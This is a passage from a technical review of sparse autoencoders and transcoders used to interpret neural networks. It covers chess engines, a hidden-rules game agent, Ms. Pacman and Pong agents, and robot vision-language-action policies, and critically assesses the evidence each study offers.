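### Five features in two units

A layer with two units can store more than two features, provided that few of them are active at once. Suppose it has to store five, A to E. It can give each one a direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

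| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D, so it has no single meaning, but each direction does. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product with each direction is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and negative for C and D, so any threshold between 0.31 and 1 picks out A.

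The scheme fails when certain features are active at the same time. If B and E are both active, their activations add up to (0.62, 0), which looks the same as a weaker A. The scheme therefore suits features that are rarely active together. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which is that neural networks use this kind of scheme to store many more features than they have dimensions.

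### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of feature activations f, and its decoder uses f to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the whole set of columns a dictionary. Training minimises

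loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the dictionary holds the five directions above and B is active at strength 2, so h = (0.62, 1.90). The decoder can rebuild h exactly as 2 × B, but also as 3.24 × A + 3.24 × C. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 for the first solution and 0.65 for the second, so training favours using B alone.

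The encoder has to produce this solution. If its weights are the five directions and every bias is −0.7, the products with h are 0.62, 2.00, 0.62, −1.62 and −1.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only B remains active, at 1.30. The reconstruction is (0.40, 1.24), the squared error is 0.49 and the total loss is 0.62. The right feature is active, but too weak. Weights 1.5 times as large and a bias of −1 would give exactly 2 for B and still keep the others at zero.

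Even then, the penalty pulls the activation down slightly, because 1.95 has a lower loss than 2. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, reduce this shrinkage by gradually changing the penalty during training until it is closer to a count of active features. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. In the example, with k = 1 and no bias, B has an activation of 2.00 and there is no error. But every input gets the same number of features, however simple or complex it is. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole.

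Some features commonly become "dead" during training, meaning that they stay at zero for almost every input. Another common problem is that training can reduce the sparsity penalty just by making activations smaller and decoder columns longer. To prevent this, Karvonen and colleagues fix the length of each column at 1, while Poupart multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

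### Better and worse lines

Poupart collected about 20,000 games from the Top Chess Engine Championship and drew 200,000 positions from them for training and 20,000 for testing. From each starting position, a program played out a better line, using the moves the network ranked highest, and worse lines, using other moves. The program ranked moves by the network's direct outputs, without the tree search's visit counts, although Poupart presents the method as a way to study the network and search together. A search might therefore rank a "worse" line above the "better" one.

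Each input to the autoencoder joins the activations for the starting position s₀ to those for a later position in one of the lines:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁺)] for the better line

h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(sₜ⁻)] for the worse line

The dictionary has 2,048 features, split into a shared group c and a distinguishing group d. A contrastive term in the loss gives the groups their roles:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first part adds up how much each shared feature differs between the two lines. A shared feature at 2 in the better line and 1.5 in the worse one adds 0.5 to the penalty. The second part multiplies each distinguishing feature's activation in one line by its activation in the other and adds up the products. A distinguishing feature at 3 in one line and 0 in the other adds nothing, but one at 3 and 1 adds 3. A further term requires the shared features to reconstruct the activations for the starting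 position.

The trained autoencoder accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations, with an average of 73 features active at a time. Poupart checked the split by training a linear probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a better or worse line.

| Features given to the probe | F1 score | Active less than 0.1% of the time | Active more than 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
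| Shared | 0.537 | 153 | 58 |
| Distinguishing | 0.566 | 0 | 119 |
| All | 0.578 | 153 | 177 |

Tossing a coin would give an F1 score of 0.5 on equal numbers of both kinds. The distinguishing features therefore separate the two kinds only slightly better than chance, and only slightly better than the shared features do. Poupart's text states that the probe did better on the shared features, but the reported scores do not support this.

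The contrastive term may explain the weak result, because it rewards any difference between the two boards. If a knight stands on f3 in one line and on e2 in the other, a feature for "knight on f3" satisfies the term perfectly, regardless of which line is better.

Calling these features planning concepts is also problematic. Jenner and colleagues gave their network only the current board and found traces of a later move in its activations, whereas Poupart gave the network the later board as well. The activations for the starting position are the same in both inputs, so everything that distinguishes the lines comes from positions that the program had already played out. The features may describe how the network processes those positions once it receives them, but they cannot show that it predicted them.

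### What the example features show

The evidence that individual features have a meaning comes from inspecting them. Poupart looked at the 16 inputs that activated a feature most, drew its activations on the board and chose examples to present. One feature seemed to concern piece safety. In one position it was active on the king, on a traditional safe square for it and on the path between the two. Another feature seemed to mark rook threats. It was active on a square from which a rook could give check and on a knight that a rook could take.

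Both descriptions are plausible, but Poupart acknowledges choosing the examples by hand, and a few boards can fit many descriptions. For example, a feature for "squares a rook can reach" might look the same on the boards shown. Poupart did not count how often the rook feature was active without a threat, or change the feature to see whether the network's move changed.

Other features were unwanted. One was active mostly on the corner square a1, whatever the position. Another was active on nearly every square in one particular line and inactive in another example, as if the autoencoder had memorised that line. Poupart also grouped the features automatically by when they were active, but features in the same group did not have similar directions. The grouping makes the dictionary easier to browse but does not confirm any of the labels.

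### Testing features against the board

Board games offer a better test, because a program can check thousands of facts about a position exactly. Karvonen and colleagues used such checks to measure the quality of autoencoders. Their chess and Othello networks were language models trained to predict the next part of a written game record, not agents trained by reinforcement learning. The chess model learned from 16 million human games. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training did not favor good moves.

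Neither model received a picture of the board, but earlier work had shown that both keep track of it internally. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and compared their features with simple facts such as "there is a knight on f3". With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, chess has 768 such facts. They used two measures:

- Coverage takes each fact, finds the single feature that predicts it best, and averages these features' F1 scores.
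- Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find features that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact. It then uses all of them together to rebuild the boards in another 1,000 games, and scores the result.

The measures can differ widely. Suppose one feature is active when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled, and another when there is a knight on f3 and the king has not castled. Neither has false positives, but each misses some of the knights. If each detects half of them, the best F1 score is 0.67, although the two features together identify every knight on f3.

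| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network control shows that the features depend on what the trained network learned, since an autoencoder can't get these scores from the game records alone. But the linear probes did better on both measures, so the autoencoders missed or split up information that was present. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, which autoencoders don't use.

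Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the usual measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, but the new measures showed that the larger ones matched the board better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the facts these measures test, so a feature for something no player has named would not raise the score. The scores also do not show whether the network uses a feature to choose its next move.

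*Playing Dumb* (2026) applies a similar check to Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of different strengths, by comparing its features with 93 labelled chess concepts.

### Transcoders on a newer Leela network

Lin and colleagues also tested features on Leela itself, using a stronger transformer than the one Jenner and colleagues studied. They replaced each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input, so its features describe what the layer does. Each transcoder had 16,384 features, of which 30 could be active on a square. Lin and colleagues also built a similar sparse replacement for attention.

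The researchers wrote a rule for each of about 20 features and measured the rule's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

| Where the feature is active | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the opponent's knights | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| On the square where the likeliest move lands | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
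| On the square where the likeliest move starts | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| On a square where queens can be exchanged | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| On a square where the opposing queen threatens mate | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

This clearly improves on choosing boards by eye, because the rules can fail. The perfect score for knights is unsurprising, since the network's input already lists the piece on each square. The tactical features are more interesting, but about a third of the mate-threat feature's activations do not fit its label. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to several narrower features sharing one concept. They also had three chess players rate how consistent each feature's activations were, without telling the players which kind of feature they were rating. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5, and ordinary neurons averaged 2.05.

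They then changed features and watched the move probabilities. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly lower than that of a pawn capture. One feature marked the squares defended by an opposing rook and was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 lowered the probability of the mating move to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated the pawn there as defended.

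In the same position, removing the "own pawn" feature from g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. The close match is good evidence for the label, but as with the cheese vector in the maze, the edit may only have hidden an object from the network. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the network had overvalued its defensive position and so missed the win. That explanation is based on one position, and removing the pawn also exposes White's queen, which is a simpler reason to move the queen.

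Their evidence for parallel reasoning has the same weakness as Cruz's, because it also relies on changes in probability. They listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves and found that the two lists overlapped by 7% on average. But if the two moves share most of the probability, a feature that helps both equally hardly changes the probability of either, so it may be missing from both lists.

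*Chessformer* trains a transcoder on Maia-3, a network that imitates human play, and labels the first 20 features from each layer. Because the features are in arbitrary order, this sample is fairer than a hand-picked one, but the labels are still assigned by inspection. For Go, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down KataGo's value estimates into the effects of particular combinations of stones, without using an autoencoder.

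### Random dictionaries

The wider doubts about sparse autoencoders come mostly from work on language models. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, the four types of autoencoder they tested each explained about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%.

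They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. If the usual measures detect real features, these autoencoders should score much worse than fully trained ones. The table gives results for BatchTopK. "Finding a concept" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature, where guessing scores 0.50. "Editing" measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's answers without altering others.

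| Version | Variation explained | Finding a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Another language model also described each feature from examples and then predicted when it would be active. Its predictions scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose decoder was kept close to random.

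Korznikov and colleagues overstate some of these figures when they conclude that their random baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Across three layers in two language models, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variation, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. But the differences were often small, and a method that finds a network's real features should easily beat random directions.

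The version that did best is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, but training can turn it far enough within this limit to reach a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. The score for finding concepts then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the result still holds, though this objection weakens it.

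Korznikov and colleagues also answer the objection that features might be meaningful in groups rather than individually. When the classifier could use five features, the best random version still reached 92% to 97% of the fully trained version's accuracy. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself, and they did not test transcoders.

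### Unreliable benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders on language models. Two measures, which both remove selected features and check whether the right concept disappears, failed badly. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. On artificial data, one ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

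The best measure used classifiers on 113 datasets. Its score varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated the test on the same autoencoder, but it still did not reliably separate similar designs. On artificial data, a simpler test of the same kind agreed fairly well with the autoencoders' true quality. This partly answers Korznikov and colleagues, because it shows that some measures do respond to real features. Chanin also cites findings that only about 30% of features reappear when an autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, and that ordinary linear classifiers find known concepts better than autoencoder features do.

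Some researchers are working on better tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a statistical way to limit the share of false discoveries among selected features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a network in which only a fixed number of neurons can be active at once, so that researchers know the right answer when they compare autoencoders with transcoders.

### Which doubts apply to policies

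In policies, as in language models, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. Poupart's 81% is therefore no evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own concepts. The bias towards common features may matter even more for an agent, since the situations that decide a game can be rare. This bias also makes the choice of data important. Leela's networks learn from self-play, but Poupart took positions from games between engines and Lin and colleagues took them from games between people. A concept that seldom comes up in those games may get no feature.

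In Karvonen and colleagues' chess model, too, linear probes identified the pieces more reliably than single autoencoder features did. A probe is probably the better tool for a concept that a researcher can already define, while an autoencoder is most useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has thought of.

The figures for random baselines and repeated training come from text, so they do not transfer directly to a policy. Someone would have to repeat those tests on one, and chess is a good place to do so. With 16,384 features in a layer, a few may fit a simple rule by chance. Lin and colleagues compared their features with ordinary neurons, but a stricter test would compare them with the best features of a transcoder whose directions stayed random.

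Changing a feature and watching the move is a stronger test than looking at boards, but it needs the same control. Autoencoders with random parts did well at editing a language model's answers, so an edit that changes Leela's move does not by itself confirm the feature's label. The rook feature passes a more specific test, because its label predicted which move would become less likely. Repeating that edit in many positions and comparing it with random edits of the same size would show how far the label can be trusted.

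## Sparse autoencoders on small agents trained from scratch

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a strong chess network uses, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. In a simple enough game, researchers can work out in advance which concepts an agent needs, then check whether the autoencoder's features match. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that has to infer an unstated rule.

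### A game with two possible rules

The agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules, which *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) introduced as a test for machine learning. The player moves coloured shapes from a board into buckets at its four corners. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece. Accepted pieces disappear and rejected ones stay in place. The player tries to clear the board with as few rejections as possible.

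Tan and colleagues used boards with nine pieces and only two rules, both of which depend on shape alone.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so one move reveals which rule applies. A perfect player guesses a rule and switches if the bucket rejects the piece. If the two rules are equally common, this player makes on average one mistake every two episodes, or about 0.056 mistakes per piece.

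The agent is a six-layer transformer with 256 activations at each position. Its input is the current board and up to eight earlier moves with their results. The agent chooses a piece's two coordinates and then a bucket. It was first trained to imitate successful moves generated by a script, after which it almost always picked a square with a piece on it but matched the script's bucket only 57.6% of the time. It then trained for 10,000 episodes with an actor-critic method.

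In the example episodes, the trained agent tries one rule and switches after a rejection. Its weights are fixed during these episodes, so it must be using the record of earlier moves. Tan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and give no error rate to compare with the ideal of 0.056.

### Training features to predict the action

They trained their autoencoder on activations from the positions where the agent is about to output a coordinate or a bucket. To the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, they added a third term:

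loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Here h is the agent's activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, z is the list of feature activations, and ℓ is the agent's scores for the possible actions. G is a linear layer that learns to predict those scores from the features. The weight α was 0.1.

This term is useful for explaining a policy because reconstruction error depends on how much of the activations a piece of information takes up, which may have little to do with its effect on behaviour. Suppose the sparsity penalty leaves room for either the colours of the pieces or the current rule. Leaving out the colours adds 25 to the reconstruction error and leaving out the rule adds 1, so an ordinary autoencoder keeps the colours, which are irrelevant in this game. If leaving out the rule also adds 400 to the squared error in the action scores, then with the new term it adds 1 + 0.1 × 400 = 41 to the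 loss, more than the 25 for the colours, so the autoencoder keeps the rule.

The drawback is that the autoencoder may construct a feature that the network does not have. For example, the network might represent "square" and "rule 1" separately and combine them only in a later layer. The autoencoder could combine them itself:

f = ReLU(square + rule 1 − 1)

This feature is active only when both are present, so it predicts bucket 2 well. It reflects what the investigator trained the autoencoder to predict, though it can look like one of the agent's own concepts. An ordinary autoencoder can also combine concepts, because doing so uses fewer active features, but the action term makes this more likely. If the activations come from the last layer, where the network has already combined the two, the feature may be the agent's own, but it then shows what the agent decided and little about how it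 reached that decision.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) instead passes the reconstructed activations through the rest of the original network and penalises changes in its output. The features must therefore preserve the information that the network's later layers use, whereas G can use any information that happens to correlate with the action.

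Tan and colleagues do not report a comparison with an autoencoder trained with α = 0, which would show how much the added term shaped the features.

### Shapes, buckets and moves

To match features to concepts, they took 10,000 decisions that the autoencoder had not seen in training and labelled each with the shape and bucket the agent chose. For each concept, they then grouped all features with a precision of at least 80% and measured how the group performed.

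| Concepts | Coverage: share of cases in which any feature in the group is active | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51.3% |
| All eight | 89.2% | 61.7% |

A group of features can be much less precise than its members. Suppose five features for bucket 2 are each active on ten decisions and right on eight. If all five are right on the same eight decisions but wrong on different ones, the group is active on 18 decisions and right on only 8, a precision of 44% compared with 80% for each feature.

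The perfect coverage for buckets is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a group of features that was always active would also have perfect coverage. The precision of such a group would average 25% over the four buckets. The actual precision of 51.3% is clearly better, but it means that when any feature in a bucket's group is active, the agent chooses a different bucket about half the time. The bucket is also part of the action that the extra loss term trains the features to predict. The shape results are more informative because the agent outputs coordinates, not shapes.

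The size of the dictionary makes chance matches more likely. One of the features is number 8,720, so there are at least 34 times as many features as activations, and the game has only eight correct pairings of shape and bucket. A feature that is active on a single decision has a precision of 0% or 100%, and a large group of such features could cover many decisions without representing anything general. Tan and colleagues mention no minimum number of decisions on which a feature must be active, and no comparison with random features, which did surprisingly well in language models.

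For actions that depend on the rule, the evidence consists of example features. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time. This fits the agent first guessing that rule 2 applies. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2, as rule 1 requires. Both features could represent particular moves rather than rules. A feature for rule 1 should be active for all four shapes under that rule, preferably before the agent has chosen a bucket.

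Tan and colleagues ran no interventions, although this agent is well suited to them. One could replace the "square to bucket 2" feature with one for bucket 0 and let the agent keep playing. If the labels are right, the agent should try bucket 0, and its response to the rejection would show whether the edit changed its belief about the rule or only one move. Harder rules would also help. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that depend on earlier accepted moves. A feature for the last bucket used would be stronger evidence, because the agent would have to remember that bucket and could not infer it from its next action.

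### Ms. Pacman and the dead features

Coleman DuPlessie studied a more complicated game, Ms. Pacman, at MIT PRIMES, a research programme for high school students. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024) presents results for one deep Q-network that plays the game. A follow-up with 24 networks, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (2026), appeared in the proceedings of a research workshop. The work is still a student project on one game and one small network design, but it reports its failures clearly.

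Each network has fewer than 880,000 parameters and sees only the current frame. DuPlessie trained each one for 20,000 games, then recorded 512 activations near its output during 20,000 more games. A top-k autoencoder then reconstructed these activations from 2,048 features, with up to 50 active at once.

In the first network, about 80% of the features were dead (never active) in 1,000 test games. In the 24 later networks, 70–85% were dead over 2,500 games. DuPlessie inspected several live features by hand. Among those that were neither very rare nor very common, most seemed interpretable, but "a large minority" did not. The paper gives no exact count. The table shows two examples from each study.

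| Feature | Share of frames | When it is active | Effect on the Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.05% | The player moves left along the bottom | Favours going on or turning up over turning back |
| 1410 | 2.39% | The player loses the last life | Favours up and right, although the game ignores the input |
| 748 | 7.97% | The player leaves the bottom right corner with a power-up | Discourages moving down or right |
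| 63 | 0.56% | Two different situations | Differs between the two |

DuPlessie argues that feature 1410 represents a concept that did not help the network in training, because the game is already lost. But a Q-network learns to predict future reward, and recognising that no more points are coming makes its prediction more accurate. The death animation also looks different from the rest of the game, so the feature may only detect an unusual image.

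For the first network, the effects in the table follow directly from the weights, because only a linear step separates the features from the Q-values. In the follow-up, DuPlessie removed single features and measured how the Q-values changed. This is an intervention, which the hidden-rules study lacks, but it covers only one decision at a time. DuPlessie suggests that features could be used to steer an agent, but reports no games played with altered features.

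The method failed on feature 63, which mixes two situations. It is active when the player is heading for a power-up in the top right corner, and also in another situation where moving right may help to catch a ghost. DuPlessie points out that more than a thousand features were unused, so the mixture cannot have the usual cause, which is a dictionary too small to give each concept its own feature.

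Dead features also make the live ones active more often. Fifty features are active on each frame, so if only 400 are alive, each is active on 12.5% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features unlikely to be interpretable if they are active on more than about 10% of frames.

### How many features does the game need?

The 24 networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. The best networks tended to have a moderate number of live features, and a curve fitted to the counts explained 33% of the variation in scores (p = 0.015). DuPlessie suggested in a 2025 talk, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, that 400–550 might be the "true" number of features for this game and size of network.

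A loose fit to 24 points is weak evidence for this conclusion. All the autoencoders had the same size and the same limit of 50 active features, and changing either could change the count. Better agents also survive longer and see more of the game, which could affect how many features are ever active.

Features can also die for reasons unrelated to the number of concepts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead features in the language model GPT-2 but 72% in the protein model AlphaFold3, using identical autoencoders. The main cause was a large average activation. If the activations hardly vary compared with their average, a feature that points away from the average can never become active. For a top-k autoencoder, they estimate the share of features that are dead before training as

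Φ(t − C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the size of the average divided by the size of the variation, t depends on the share of features that can be active, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. With DuPlessie's 50 out of 2,048 features, t is 1.97. The formula gives about 1% dead features for γ = 1 and 71% for γ = 3.

A moderately large average could therefore produce the figures for Ms. Pacman. DuPlessie's autoencoder had a bias that could learn to subtract the average, but Simon and colleagues found that this takes too long when γ is high. Subtracting the average before training solved the problem in their models, and this would be easy to test on the Q-networks. Some features also died because the activations varied in only a few directions, which may be common in agents that play simple games.

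### Pong in three neurons

Superposition, which sparse autoencoders are meant to undo, may be rare in agents for simple games. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks used superposition when the features were sparse. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave the two most important ones their own directions and dropped the rest. An agent for a simple game may be closer to the second case because the same features matter almost all the time, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles in Pong.

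In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave agents convolutional layers with random weights and trained only the layers above them. The first trained layer had 64 neurons, but in some Pong agents only one to three were ever noticeably active. Turning off the active neurons made the agents lose every point, while turning off all the others hardly changed the score.

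The agents with one or two active neurons lost by about 1 to 12 points on average. But an agent with three active neurons played expertly, winning by about 19 points. Two of its neurons mainly distinguished the actions. The third carried almost no information about the action but tracked the state's value, and removing it cut the winning margin from 19.4 to 7.4 points.

Researchers can list three neurons without an autoencoder. The neurons may still mix several quantities, but an autoencoder is poorly suited to separating quantities that are all relevant at once. It might split a continuous quantity, such as the height of the ball, into several ranges and give each range its own feature.

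The number of features found in the next layer could be misleading. Another agent had three active neurons in one layer and 46 in the next. An autoencoder trained on the later layer could find dozens of features, although all of them would be functions of the same three activations.

The result does not show that ordinary agents use only a few neurons, because most agents learn their vision layers, and Norton's Pong agents that did so used 58 to 64 of the 64 neurons. However, many active neurons can carry much the same information. In a Breakout agent with trained vision, more than 50 neurons were active, but the next layer's activations varied in only about four to nine independent directions, depending on how much randomness the game had. Even with random vision, agents need more neurons for more complicated games, with 19–26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders.

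The Sokoban network provides more direct evidence that autoencoders may add little to the interpretation of small agents. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes autoencoders trained on the 32 channels of each layer. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders learned was already present in a single channel.

### Learning from the agent's own games

Ms. Pacman has no built-in randomness, so a trained agent plays the same game every time unless some is added. Without it, DuPlessie's first agent always scored exactly 2,130 points. To vary the data, DuPlessie made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time, but the recordings still came from situations the agent usually reaches. Some "dead" features might become active in other situations. DuPlessie also ran games in which the agents had no control for the first ten seconds, and they often coped.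 Recordings of such games could be used to test whether the dead features become active.

The hidden-rules agent has a similar problem. Only about 5% of an ideal player's decisions are rejected moves, so the moments that show how the agent infers the rule are a small part of the autoencoder's training data.

An agent's habits can also affect how it stores features. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that has to store three features in two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 never occur together after one action, but often do after another. If the agent always takes the first action, the best code puts features 1 and 2 on the same line, which does no harm because they never occur together. With this code, the second action returns −0.5, compared with 0 for the first. The second action would return 0.5 with a code adapted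 to it, but the agent's habit of taking the first prevents it from learning this.

An autoencoder could not separate features 1 and 2 in this agent, however large its dictionary, because the agent stores them in the same direction. This might also explain why DuPlessie's feature 63 activates in two situations, if those situations rarely occur together in the agent's games. One could test this by editing the screen so that both situations occur at once and checking whether the agent confuses them.

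## Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

Many of the policies that now control robot arms have billions of parameters, so a sparse autoencoder is more useful for them than for an agent that plays Pong with three neurons. Many of these large policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output movements of the arm and its gripper. After the robot carries out the movements, the camera takes a new picture and the model runs again.

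OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter language model that outputs each movement as seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 values. Another model, π0.5, has a backbone that processes the image and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, that refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements.

Most of these policies were not trained with reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* explains that developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it to imitate expert demonstrations. OpenVLA and π0.5 both learned this way, and the studies used versions fine-tuned for simulated tasks or for a particular robot. World-action models, a related kind, also learn to predict how the scene will change. Developers can add a stage of reinforcement learning, but none of the studies described here reports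 using a model that had one.

A robot policy trained only by imitation has no critic and no reward to predict. If researchers find a feature in it that predicts failure, the feature probably represents something other than expected reward, such as how the scene looks when things go wrong.

### Steering without an autoencoder

The 2025 steering work used single neurons instead of an autoencoder. The researchers argued that autoencoders need a lot of data and give results that depend on the dataset, while open robot datasets are small. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Comparing this vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers picked groups of neurons whose words related to "fast", "slow" or "up", and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot moved.

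The simulation experiments covered ten long tasks, with ten episodes per task in each setting. Steering OpenVLA with the "fast" neurons moved the arm about 28% further per step on average than steering it with the "slow" ones. The difference varied widely, and in the weakest setting it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The researchers also steered π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a physical UR5 arm, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed. The "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy lower, but the "high" neurons and randomly chosen ones made little difference. The height test was closed-loop, but in the speed test the researchers computed the steered movements at every step and let the robot carry out only the unsteered ones.

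A later attempt to use the method on another robot failed. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, told π0.5 to "approach the chips" and increased the activation of neurons for red or yellow. Over ten episodes per condition, the arm did not consistently go to the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. The test used a different model from the original and steered towards a colour instead of a height, so it was not an exact replication. The neurons were in the backbone, where Jin and colleagues found that changing single autoencoder features had little effect on π0.5.

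### Three claims about a feature

Four studies from 2026 trained autoencoders on robot policies. In May, Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to events such as a grasp. In June, *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do) compared vision-language-action models with world-action models. In October, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown) reported features that accompany success and failure. In November, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues) used features to flag failures and describe what went wrong.

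All four studies used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. One set, LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks. Two of the studies also used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for robots with two arms.

| Study | Policies | Layers and number of features | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5 | OpenVLA, layer 31: 32,768; π0.5, four layers in each part: 2,048 (backbone) and 1,024 (action expert) | 2,000 per policy |
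| Mai and colleagues | Seven | Last or nearly last layer of each part: 4,096 to 28,672 per policy on LIBERO | Up to 2,000 per policy |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA | Layer 0: 2,048 | 500 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA, π0.5 | OpenVLA, layer 20: 16,384; LingBot-VLA, layer 22: 3,072; π0.5, layers 7, 11 and 15: 8,192 (backbone) and 4,096 (action expert) | 600 for OpenVLA, 200 for LingBot-VLA, 478 for π0.5 in simulation and 41 on a real arm |

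A feature may predict that an episode will fail, have a meaning that a person can name, and affect how the episode goes when it is changed. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a feature can predict failure even if changing it would not prevent the failure. The studies differ in which claims they tested and in what they used for comparison.

| Study | Predicts the outcome | Has a nameable meaning | Changes the episode |
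|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Tested against raw activations | Not tested for single features | Tested in closed loop against random features and other directions |
| Mai and colleagues | Tested with and without one type of feature | Three broad types, assigned by a classifier | Not tested |
| Rogers and colleagues | Tested against raw activations | Tested against shuffled descriptions | Not tested |
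| Ahmed and colleagues | Tested against raw activations | Tested on new episodes against raw coordinates and random directions | Tested in closed loop, in simulation only |

### Switching features off

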